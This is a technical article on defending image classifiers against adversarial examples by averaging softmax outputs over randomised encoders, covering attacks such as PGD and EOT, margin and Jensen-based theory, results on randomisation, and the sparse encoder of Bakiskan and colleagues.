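# Averaging softmax outputs over randomised encoders as a defence against adversarial examples, and when it helps

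## Adversarial examples, randomised encoders and softmax averaging

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, chains of numerical operations whose weights come from training on labelled pictures. The last layer of such a network gives one raw score, or logit, for each class. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

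softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here z is the list of logits and i is a class. The classifier returns the class with the highest softmax value. Researchers usually call these values class probabilities, but Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that very often they are not. When a network assigns 0.99 to a label, it can be wrong far more than 1% of the time.

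An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Li and colleagues show two pictures of a bagel that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels the second one a piano. Adversarial examples predate deep learning. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had found them against linear spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradients to generate them against neural networks.

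The alteration has to be limited, because otherwise the attacker could replace the bagel with a piano. The limit is called the attack budget, ε. For small colour pictures the usual choice is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each pixel value may change by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker can change 3,072 numbers at once.

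Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test pictures that it still labels correctly after a stated attack. Some papers report conditional adversarial accuracy, which counts only the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. For example, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy and 50% conditional adversarial accuracy has an adversarial accuracy of 40%.

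The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the designer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 CIFAR-10 models trained this way. At a budget of 8/255, the most robust has 93.6% clean and 75.28% adversarial accuracy, and the mean adversarial accuracy is 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean pictures. These figures are a reasonable baseline for judging the results of averaging.

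### How an attacker finds one

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It needs a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier does worse on input x with true label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. The attacker starts at the original picture, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

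xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. Each value moves by a small fixed step α in that direction, and Π then clips it back to within ε of where it began. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative loss.)

Computing that gradient requires access to the network, so results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see either the class scores (a score-based attack) or just the final label (a decision-based attack). In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on one model, often a substitute they built, and applies it to another.

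An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. NIST treats this as part of the white-box case, but it helps to distinguish the two, because an attacker can have every weight and still run an off-the-shelf attack that happens to fail against the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no one can automate this design work and that each defence needs its own attack.

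For a randomised defence, the threat model must also specify what the attacker knows about the randomness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that a white-box attacker knows its distribution but not the particular values drawn at test time.

### Randomised encoders

A randomised encoder transforms its input partly at random, so the same image gives a somewhat different result each time. A draw is one run of the encoder, with its randomness fixed for that run.

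Random resizing is the simplest example. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarge a 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then place it at a random position in a 331×331 frame padded with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible versions of one image. They reasoned that a perturbation computed over many gradient steps fits one exact arrangement of pixels and stops working after a small shift.

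Another option is to add noise. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues insert Gaussian noise before every convolution layer (a layer that scans its input with small filters), so the deeper layers are randomised too.

The encoder can also drop features at random. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) compare each 4-by-4 patch of a CIFAR-10 picture with a dictionary of 500 patterns and keep the 50 strongest matches. They then delete each match with probability 0.95, which leaves two or three on average, and discard any remaining match too weak to be safe from the attacker. A decoder turns what is left into an array the size of the picture, and an ordinary classifier labels it. If an attacker pushes a false pattern into the top 50, it has only a 5% chance of surviving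 the random deletion in any one draw. The same kind of random deletion is commonly used in training, where it is called dropout, but here it continues at test time.

The randomness can also be elsewhere. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), a paper on hardware faults as a source of robustness, reviews earlier defences and distinguishes randomness in inputs, intermediate features and network parameters. The averaging works the same way in each case.

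A random draw that discards information about the attack also discards information about the picture. Models differ in how much their output changes from draw to draw. Invariance is the degree to which the prediction stays the same across draws, and if it is perfect, averaging gives the same prediction as a single draw.

### The averaging rule

Write fₑ for the e-th draw of the encoder, including any decoder, and g for the classifier behind it, which returns logits. The defender runs the same input E times and averages the softmax outputs:

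hᵢ(x) = (1/E) Σₑ softmaxᵢ( g(fₑ(x)) )

Bakiskan and colleagues use this rule. E is the ensemble size, and the averaged classifier returns the class with the highest hᵢ(x).

Suppose the picture shows a cat, the classes are cat, dog and frog, and three draws give the logits below. In draw 1 the exponentials are 148.41, 1 and 12.18, which add up to 161.60 (after rounding), so the probability of cat is 148.41 / 161.60 = 0.918.

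| Draw | Logits (cat, dog, frog) | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(frog) | Top class by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0, 0.0, 2.5 | 0.918 | 0.006 | 0.075 | cat |
| 2 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 | 0.310 | 0.379 | 0.310 | dog |
| 3 | 0.0, 4.0, 3.9 | 0.010 | 0.520 | 0.470 | dog |
| Mean | 2.00, 1.73, 2.47 | 0.413 | 0.302 | 0.285 | cat |

The mean probability of cat is (0.918 + 0.310 + 0.010) / 3 = 0.413, and the averaged classifier is right. Its margin, the true class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, is 0.413 − 0.302 = 0.111. A majority vote over the three labels gives dog, by two to one. Voting ignores confidence, so the near-tie in draw 2 counts as much as the confident prediction in draw 1.

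Averaging the logits and then applying softmax gives a third answer, frog. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a single draw that nearly rules out a class can stop it from winning. Draw 3 nearly rules out cat and draw 1 nearly rules out dog, while frog's probability never falls below 0.075. These numbers are contrived. All three rules return the same class whenever that class leads in every draw.

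A defender who uses a single draw (E = 1) is right only if it is draw 1, and the same picture may get a different label on the next attempt. As E grows, the output varies less and the averaged classifier approaches the limiting classifier, which is deterministic and uses the expected softmax output over all the encoder's randomness. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) defines its defence by this expectation and approximates it with a finite number of draws. It contrasts averaging with the majority vote used in most earlier work, and favours averaging based on its own tests.

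Averaging also discards the spread of the softmax outputs across draws. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier* (2019) keeps this information by training a second classifier on the whole distribution of outputs.

Averaging can also happen inside the network. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, compute feature maps for copies of the image shifted by a few pixels, realign the maps and average them. The remaining layers then run only once. The shifts need not be random, since the method can use every shift of up to d pixels in each direction. This takes (2d + 1)² passes, or 9 for d = 1 and 49 for d = 3. The result is the same as averaging the logits if only a linear layer follows the averaged features, but generally differs from both logit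 and softmax averaging if nonlinear layers follow.

Averaging separately trained networks is an older idea, and the formula looks identical, but the defender has to store every network. Liu and colleagues point out that one copy of AlexNet, an early image network, takes 240 MB, so a hundred would take 24 GB. A randomised encoder can supply any number of draws from one set of weights, though each draw still requires a forward pass. Because the draws share weights, they presumably also share weaknesses, which separately trained networks might avoid.

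### Attacking a random target

Against a randomised encoder, plain PGD gets a different gradient every time, and a step that raises the loss for one draw may do nothing for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging the gradient over N fresh draws at each step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( (1/N) Σᵣ ∇ₓ Lᵣ(xₜ, y) ) )

Lᵣ is the loss on draw r. The attacker's N need not equal the defender's E. By default, Bakiskan and colleagues use 20 steps with 40 draws each, so each picture needs 800 gradient computations, compared with 20 for plain PGD.

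This formula averages the losses of single draws, but an attacker who wants to defeat the averaged classifier may prefer the loss of the averaged probability. In the cat example, the three cross-entropy losses average about 1.97, mostly because of draw 3, which is already misclassified. The loss of the averaged probability is about 0.88. Its gradient is a weighted average of the single-draw gradients, with weights proportional to each draw's probability for the true class, so about three quarters of the weight falls on draw 1, which is keeping the averaged prediction correct. Both versions are called EOT, so "PGD with EOT" could mean either.

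Some encoders also contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding to a few fixed values. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs that step normally in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The identity function is often good enough. An evaluation that skips such measures can be misled by gradient masking, where the classifier appears robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples within the budget still exist. Athalye and colleagues identify randomness as one cause of gradient masking.

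### Where the practice came from

In a paper posted in 2017, Xie and colleagues used one random pattern per prediction in their main tests. They averaged predictions over 30 patterns only for their entry in that year's NIPS competition on adversarial defences. The entry, which also used an adversarially trained network, came second out of 107. In 2018, Liu and colleagues made averaging part of the method itself. Their Random Self-Ensemble adds noise during both training and testing and sums the probability outputs, which picks the same class as averaging them. They reported large gains over earlier defences.

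Athalye and colleagues soon reduced the accuracy of the random resizing and padding defence to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of new defences that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, though many of those attacks were still too weak.

Averaging makes the prediction less variable, which should help on clean pictures but also gives the attacker a more stable target. We therefore need to establish against which attackers averaging still raises adversarial accuracy, and how many forward passes per picture this requires.

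## Theory: what averaging does before and after the attacker adapts

### One input, many draws

Take a single input, attacked or not, and the wrong class that comes closest to winning on it. For each draw, subtract this rival's probability from the true class's probability. The resulting margins vary from draw to draw, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The margin of the averaged classifier is the mean of E independent margins, so it has the same mean μ but a smaller standard deviation, s/√E. For large E its distribution is close to normal, which gives

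Pr(correct) ≈ Φ(μ√E / s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. More draws make the result more predictable without changing μ, so the averaged classifier becomes reliably right if μ is positive and reliably wrong if μ is negative.

In the table below, s is 0.4. The first two rows each show a single input with a mean margin of +0.1 or −0.1, and the last two rows mix the two kinds of input in different proportions.

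| | E = 1 | E = 10 | E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct label, μ = +0.1 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Chance of a correct label, μ = −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy if 80% of inputs have μ = +0.1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy if 40% of inputs have μ = +0.1 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

As E grows, accuracy approaches the share of inputs with a positive mean margin. If that share is 80%, accuracy rises from 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56 at E = 1 towards 0.80. If it is 40%, accuracy falls from 0.48 towards 0.40. Predictions settle after a few draws for inputs with large margins and much later for those with small margins, so accuracy on a real test set could rise at first and then fall.

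The formula is rough at E = 1, because real margins lie between −1 and 1 and their distribution can be skewed. In the cat example, two of the three draws were wrong although the mean margin was positive. The strongest rival can also change from draw to draw, which helps the defender. Measured against each draw's own strongest rival, the three cat margins average 0.088, while the averaged classifier's margin is 0.111.

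A decent classifier has a positive mean margin μ on most clean pictures, so averaging raises clean accuracy. Under attack, the effect of averaging depends on how far the attack lowers μ. If plain PGD or a transfer attack leaves μ above zero on most pictures, adversarial accuracy rises with E. An attacker who targets the average tries to push μ below zero, and where this succeeds, extra draws make misclassification more likely.

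Averaging reduces accuracy even when the mean is only slightly below zero. At μ = −0.01, a single draw is right 49% of the time, an average over 100 draws 40% of the time, and an average over 10,000 draws less than 1% of the time.

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, reached a similar conclusion for ensembles in general, such as random forests and sets of separately trained networks. They summarise their results for measures like classification error by saying that adding models keeps improving an ensemble of good models and keeps worsening an ensemble of bad ones.

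### Draws for the attack and draws for the prediction

The attacker and the defender normally use different draws. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analysed this mismatch. They assume that the class scores are linear in the input, at least close to the original picture. An attack then fails if the perturbation is shorter than the distance to the decision boundary in the direction of the attack:

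distance = margin / (‖g‖ · cos α)

The margin is the difference between two class scores in the defender's draws, and g is its gradient. The angle α lies between the attacker's perturbation and the direction that lowers the defender's margin fastest. If α is 90° or more, the attack fails however long the perturbation is. An attacker who averages over more draws gets a less noisy direction, so α shrinks and the attack gets stronger. In the experiments, accuracy under attack fell for all models as the attacker used more draws.

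More draws on the defender's side also shrink α, which would by itself weaken the defence, but they shorten g too, because averaging gradients cancels some of their noise. Däubener and Fischer show that the expected value of ‖g‖ · cos α does not depend on the number of prediction draws, and conclude that robustness does not either.

In terms of the margin argument, they have shown that the mean margin after the attack is the same for every E. Its spread still depends on E, so accuracy can change. They tested six models with a one-step gradient attack that used 100 draws. Here are three of them, with accuracy in percent:

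| Model | Clean, E = 1 | Clean, E = 100 | Attacked, E = 1 | Attacked, E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights ("infinite mixture"), Fashion-MNIST | 79.15 | 85.72 | 44.67 | 47.96 |
| Input noise of variance 0.1, Fashion-MNIST | 85.76 | 88.27 | 40.63 | 39.67 |
| Dropout with probability 0.6, CIFAR-10 | 92.68 | 93.69 | 47.18 | 47.02 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, averaging raised clean accuracy for all six models. Adversarial accuracy rose or fell by less than one percentage point for five of them, which fits the paper's conclusion. The infinite mixture gained 3.3 points, more than the variation between repeated runs. Its outputs also varied about two and a half times as much between draws as those of the other random-weight network, so averaging had more variation to remove. The changes in the other five models may be small partly because the attack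 left accuracy between 36% and 48%, near the level at which gains and losses cancel in the mixture above. Under a stronger attack, averaging might reduce accuracy more clearly.

### A guarantee for cross-entropy but not for accuracy

Averaging does have one guarantee that holds for every input and every attack. Let p(x, r) be the true class's probability on input x in draw r. The cross-entropy loss of that draw is −log p(x, r). The negative logarithm is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and for such functions Jensen's inequality gives

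−log( meanᵣ p(x, r) ) ≤ meanᵣ( −log p(x, r) )

The left side is the loss of the limiting classifier, and the right side is the expected loss of one draw. They are equal only if the true class has the same probability in almost every draw. In the cat example, the left side was 0.88 and the right side was 1.97.

The inequality survives an attack. It holds at every point x′ within the budget, so it also holds between the two maxima:

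max over x′ of the limiting classifier's loss
≤ max over x′ of the expected single-draw loss
≤ expected value, over draws, of the single draw's maximum loss

In the first line, the attacker knows the limiting classifier perfectly and attacks it directly. In the second, the attacker chooses one perturbation without knowing which draw the defender will get. In the third, the attacker sees the draw and can tailor the perturbation to it. Even a perfect adaptive attack cannot make the limiting classifier's cross-entropy worse than that of a single draw.

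Intermediate ensemble sizes have expected losses in between. An average over E draws is also the average of E smaller averages, each leaving out one draw. By Jensen's inequality, its loss is at most the mean loss of those smaller averages, so the expected loss never rises when the defender adds a draw. Mattei and Garreau proved that this guarantee holds if and only if the loss is convex.

Classification error is not convex, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the true class loses its lead. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class has probability 0.55 in 60% of draws and 0.10 in the other 40%. A single draw is wrong 40% of the time. The mean probability is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37, so the limiting classifier is always wrong, even though cross-entropy improves from 1.28 to 0.99. A paper could therefore correctly report that averaging lowers the loss under attack, even if averaging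 also lowers adversarial accuracy.

Majority votes between two classes have a weaker guarantee for classification error. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses Markov's inequality to prove that a vote's error, with or without an attack, is at most twice the average error of its members, because the vote is wrong only if at least half of the members are. Softmax averaging does not have this guarantee if error is measured by counting wrong labels. For example, if the true class has probability 0.51 in 98% of draws and 0 in the rest, only 2% of draws are wrong, but the mean probability is 0.4998, so the averaged classifier is wrong. The bound does hold if a member's error is defined as the probability it gives to the wrong class.

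Jensen's inequality also compares the averaged classifier only with single draws of the same randomised defence, so it does not show whether either is better than the original network without an encoder.

### A model in which averaging restores the undefended classifier

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a model simple enough for that comparison to be exact. The input is a single number x, and the label y is −1 or +1 equally often. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1. The attacker may move x by at most ε. The figures below use ε = 0.5.

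With no defence, the classifier returns the sign of x, which is the best possible rule for clean data. It is right with probability Φ(1) = 0.841. The attacker moves each input by 0.5 towards the wrong side, so adversarial accuracy is Φ(1 − 0.5) = 0.691. Conditional adversarial accuracy is 0.691 / 0.841 = 0.822.

The defender now adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1, without retraining the classifier. This shifts the class means to 0 and 2 and widens both classes to a standard deviation of √2, but the boundary stays at 0. The classifier is right on half of the −1 inputs and on Φ(2/√2) = 0.921 of the +1 inputs, so clean accuracy is 0.711. Under attack, these fractions fall to Φ(−0.5/√2) = 0.362 and Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.856, so accuracy is 0.609.

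Retraining on noisy inputs moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the shifted classes. Clean accuracy recovers to Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 and adversarial accuracy to Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.638.

After retraining, more than half of the draws land above the boundary exactly when x is positive, because the noise is symmetric around 1. With enough votes, the defended classifier therefore returns the sign of x, as it did with no defence. Averaging softmax outputs gives the same result in the limit if the probabilities are symmetric around the boundary, as in logistic regression.

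| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Conditional adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |
| Noise, one draw | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 |
| Noise and retraining, one draw | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 |
| Noise, retraining and many votes | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |

In the last two rows, voting raises clean accuracy by 8.1 percentage points and adversarial accuracy by 5.3, but these gains only undo the damage that the noise did. The defender runs many forward passes to get back the original classifier. A designer can detect this only by also testing the undefended network under an equally strong attack.

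Conditional adversarial accuracy is misleading in the other direction. It rises from 0.822 to 0.857 when the defender adds noise, even though the classifier gets fewer attacked inputs right. It rises because the noise causes errors on many vulnerable inputs before the attack begins, and the conditional measure excludes those inputs.

Even that apparent gain requires using the same draw before and after the attack, as Gao and colleagues do in defining the measure. A deployed defence would normally use a fresh draw, which would lower the retrained classifier's conditional adversarial accuracy from 0.839 to about 0.72, well below the undefended 0.822. With no attack, an input classified correctly on the first draw would be classified correctly on a second only about 83% of the time.

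Adversarial accuracy can approach that of the undefended classifier with only a few draws. If the defender averages the noisy scores from E draws instead of votes, the noise variance is σ²/E and adversarial accuracy is Φ((1 − ε) / √(1 + σ²/E)). Ten draws give 0.683, compared with 0.638 for one draw and 0.691 for the undefended classifier.

### The theorem and its assumptions

From this model, Gao and colleagues prove that the defended classifier's robustness strictly decreases as it becomes more invariant to the noise. They also found this trade-off in experiments with image classifiers. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* lists the assumptions that the defence only adds noise to x, that the classifier can adapt only by moving its boundary, and that voting comes after retraining and uses many votes. The noise has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and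 the budget is ε = 1.

In the theorem, invariance means agreement with the undefended classifier, whereas elsewhere the word usually means agreement between draws. Robustness means conditional adversarial accuracy. At ε = 1, the attacker can move each class's mean exactly onto the undefended boundary, and adversarial accuracy over all inputs is then 0.5 wherever the defender puts the boundary, with or without voting. Conditional adversarial accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.658 with retraining and to 0.594 with voting, but only because its denominator, clean accuracy, rises. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that averaging makes the classifier fail on more attacked inputs.

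Whether that happens depends on the budget. At ε = 0.5, voting raised adversarial accuracy over all inputs from 0.638 to 0.691. At ε = 1.5 it lowers it from 0.362 to 0.309. This is the margin argument again. After the attack, the share of inputs still on the correct side of the undefended boundary is 69% at ε = 0.5, 50% at ε = 1 and 31% at ε = 1.5, and voting moves accuracy towards that share. (At the largest budget, a classifier that always returned the same label would beat both, with 50%.)

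The model's main limitation is that it assumes the undefended classifier is already optimal on clean data and the noise only blurs and shifts the input. Averaging removes the blur and retraining corrects the shift, so no protection remains. Real networks have irregular decision boundaries, which averaging can change. Suppose a network labels every x correctly except within one interval of width 0.2. If the attacker can reach that interval from a given input, the undefended network fails. If the defender adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, at most 8% of draws land in the interval, wherever the attacker moves x. A single draw is then right at least 92% of the time, and a majority vote over many draws is always right. In this example, averaging gives robustness that no adaptive attack within the budget can remove. Certified guarantees for Gaussian noise rely on the same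 effect.

The model also leaves out encoders that discard information. The encoder of Bakiskan and colleagues selects the same 50 strongest pattern matches in every draw, so averaging cannot undo the selection, and the limiting classifier differs from the undefended one. The theorem does not determine whether that classifier is more robust or only harder to attack with gradients.

Gao and colleagues conclude more broadly that defences of this type add no inherent robustness and only appear robust because they introduce errors. That describes their model well. For other encoders it is a hypothesis, which can be tested by attacking the limiting classifier as strongly as possible.

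### Can randomness beat every deterministic classifier?

The limiting classifier is deterministic, so a defender who averages over many draws gives up any advantage from unpredictability. Theorists have disagreed about whether such an advantage exists. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that does better, and reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Other theorists proved that, for two classes, deterministic classifiers can reach the best possible adversarial accuracy.

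Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, explain much of the conflict. The 2020 proof applies to a regularised attacker, whose objective includes a penalty term, while the opposing results allow the defender to choose from all possible classifiers. In practice, a designer can choose only from a limited family, such as networks of a certain size. Later evidence also weakens the empirical claim. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that recent work had found existing randomised ensembles, which pick one classifier at random for each prediction, more vulnerable than their designers first claimed.

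For a limited family, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact condition. Suppose the defender picks a classifier at random, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Adversarial risk is the expected error under the best attack, or one minus adversarial accuracy. Then

risk of the random choice = average risk of the members − average matching penny gap

The gap is named after the game of matching pennies, in which a predictable player loses. For each input, it is the share of members that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool at once. If two classifiers are both vulnerable, but never to the same perturbation, each has a risk of 1 on that input and an even random choice between them has a risk of 1/2. The paper gives an extreme example with infinitely many linear classifiers around one point. The attacker can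 fool each of them, but no two with the same perturbation, so the risk of a random choice is 0.

This also shows when averaging is better than choosing a member at random. Suppose there are two classes, and let v be the largest share of members that one perturbation can fool on a given input. Under that perturbation, a random member is wrong with probability v, while a majority vote is always wrong if v is above 1/2 and always right if it is below. If a perturbation can fool only one of three classifiers at a time, the random choice fails a third of the time and the vote never fails. If v is 0.6, the vote always fails, but the random choice is still right 40% of the time. Softmax averaging works much like a majority vote, but gives confident members more weight.

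If the members' decision boundaries are parallel, the gap is zero, because a single perturbation that crosses the farthest boundary within reach fools every member that is vulnerable on that input. In the model of Gao and colleagues, each noise value only moves the boundary along a line, so the boundaries are parallel and no random choice can beat the best single one. Randomness can help only if different draws are vulnerable to different perturbations.

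Noise can also limit how large v gets. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) considers Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an attacker who can change the picture by at most α in Euclidean distance. The distributions of noisy versions of the original and attacked pictures overlap, which limits how well any network can tell them apart. The attacker can therefore raise the error of a single draw by at most 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1. For α = 0.5, this bound is 0.38 with σ = 0.5 and 0.20 with σ = 1.

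The same bound has different consequences for an average than for a single draw. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can reduce the share of correct draws by at most 0.2. If that share starts at 0.9, it stays at or above 0.7, and a majority vote is still right. If it starts at 0.6, it can fall to 0.4, so the accuracy of a single draw falls by 20 percentage points while the vote changes from right to wrong. The bound is also weak for the usual attack budget on CIFAR-10. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. Even with σ = 1, as large as the whole range of pixel values, the bound allows error to rise by 62 percentage points.

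Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) proved that, for any randomised classifier with two classes, some threshold on the vote share gives a deterministic classifier that is at least as robust. A defender who can use any decision rule therefore doesn't need randomness, but the threshold may have to differ from 1/2. Suppose that under the best attack, 40% of draws still return class 1 on inputs from class 1, while 10% wrongly return class 1 on inputs from class 0. If the classes are equally common, a single draw has a risk of (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. Majority vote gets every class 1 input wrong, for a risk of 0.5, while a threshold of 0.25 reduces the risk to 0. In this example the average still separates the classes, and the errors come from the standard rule for turning it into a label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also gives a general way to remove the randomness from classifiers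 that add noise to their input, without losing performance.

With three or more classes, a randomised classifier can be more accurate under attack than any deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) illustrates this with five equally likely points in a ring, each from a different class. The attacker can move each point anywhere within a distance ε, and the regions of neighbouring points overlap. A deterministic classifier protects a point only if it returns that point's label throughout its region, so it cannot protect two neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five points, which limits its accuracy to 40%. A randomised classifier can return each of the two labels with probability 1/2 wherever regions overlap, which gives every point an accuracy of at least 50%.

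Averaging cannot improve on the randomised classifier here. The two labels are exactly tied, so the average of a finite number of draws is still equally likely to favour either one. Any fixed rule for breaking the tie gives a deterministic classifier, and accuracy drops to 40% or less.

In other constructed examples, the advantage of randomness approaches 50 percentage points. In many arrangements it has no advantage, including one with four points in which three regions share a common overlap. For a finite set of points, randomness can help only if the regions overlap in certain patterns, such as a ring of at least four regions in which only neighbours overlap (Gnecco Heredia et al., 2025). If no two points of different classes are within 2ε of each other, regions of different classes do not overlap. The best deterministic classifier then already has zero adversarial risk, so randomness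 cannot improve on it.

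## The sparse randomised encoder: what its own experiments show

Theory does not settle whether averaging helps an encoder that discards information, so the evidence must come from experiments. The sparse encoder of Bakiskan and colleagues is a good main case because they averaged softmax outputs over its random draws and designed several attacks for it. They also retrained it with individual parts removed, which gives some idea of how much the averaging contributes.

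### From picture to signs

The encoder takes overlapping 4-by-4 patches from each CIFAR-10 picture, moving two pixels at a time. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 patches of 48 numbers each. Its dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has many more patterns, or atoms, than a patch has numbers. It has 500 atoms, which a standard algorithm learns from unlabelled clean pictures by searching for patterns that can rebuild each patch as a weighted sum of only a few of them.

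For an atom d and a patch x, the encoder computes the coefficient c = Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ, which is large if the patch resembles the atom and strongly negative if it resembles the atom's inverse. Three steps follow:

1. Keep the T = 50 coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the other 450 to zero.
2. Delete each of the 50 with probability p = 0.95.
3. Replace each remaining coefficient with its sign, times a constant for that atom, if |c| ≥ β · ε · ‖d‖₁. Otherwise set it to zero.

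Here ε is the attack budget, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the atom's entries, and β is 3. The decoder has three layers, and the classifier is a ResNet-32. In the main design, the decoder and classifier train together on clean pictures only to get the label right, so the decoder's output need not look like the original picture.

### Why the attacker cannot flip a sign

The threshold in step 3 relies on a limit to how far an attacker can move a coefficient. Dividing c by ‖d‖₁ gives a weighted average of the patch's pixel values, some of them with a minus sign. If no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, neither does the average (a case of Hölder's inequality). With β = 3, a coefficient passes the threshold only if its average is at least 24/255 in absolute value. To turn a plus into a minus, the attacker would have to move the average from +24/255 or higher to −24/255 or lower,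 which is at least six times the 8/255 limit.

Suppose a patch had only four pixel values, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the atom was (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The coefficient is 0.2 and ‖d‖₁ is 2, so the average is 0.1, or 25.5/255, and the encoder outputs a plus. An attacker can reduce the average to 17.5/255 by lowering the first two values and raising the other two by 8/255 each. This changes the output to zero, but the average is still far too high to produce a minus.

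The guarantee covers only signs. An attacker can still erase a coefficient whose average lies between 24/255 and 32/255, or push one between 16/255 and 24/255 over the threshold. Step 1 is also vulnerable, because a tiny change can swap the 50th and 51st largest coefficients when they are almost equal. Bakiskan and colleagues believe attacks work by changing the top 50.

Bakiskan's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes an earlier front end from the same group that tried to close such gaps. Training pushed its coefficients away from the thresholds, and the group proved that no perturbation gets through if no coefficients remain near a threshold. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the front end reached 70.8% adversarial accuracy, compared with 86.7% for adversarial training. It did not work on CIFAR-10, because patches vary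 too much and most coefficients stayed close to a threshold.

The random deletion in step 2 removes true and false coefficients at the same rate. If an attacker gets 10 false atoms into the top 50 of a patch, a fifth of the coefficients are false before the deletion and, on average, a fifth are false after it. But only two or three coefficients survive per patch, so often none of them is false. The chance that all 10 false atoms are deleted is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. If the attacker did this to every patch, about 135 of the 225 patches would contain no false atom in a given draw.

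Averaging over ten draws does not change that share. It only makes the prediction depend less on which patches happen to escape.

### What happened as the ensemble grew

Bakiskan and colleagues tried ensemble sizes (E) from 1 to 10 and chose 10, which performed best. Averaging raised clean accuracy by up to 5%. If this means percentage points, clean accuracy rose from about 75% with a single draw to 80.06% with the average over ten. Adversarial accuracy also rose with E. Since 10 was the largest size they tried, the experiment does not show where the gains would stop.

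Neither the text nor the figure's caption names the attack behind the adversarial curve. This is a serious gap, because the reported accuracy of the full defence ranges from 39.53% to 79.48% depending on the attack. By the margin argument, averaging should help under a weak attack. Under the strongest one, the averaged classifier gets most images wrong, and increasing E could raise or lower accuracy. With two classes, extra draws would tend to reinforce the errors, but CIFAR-10 has ten, so the true class may still come out ahead on average if the wrong draws disagree with one another.

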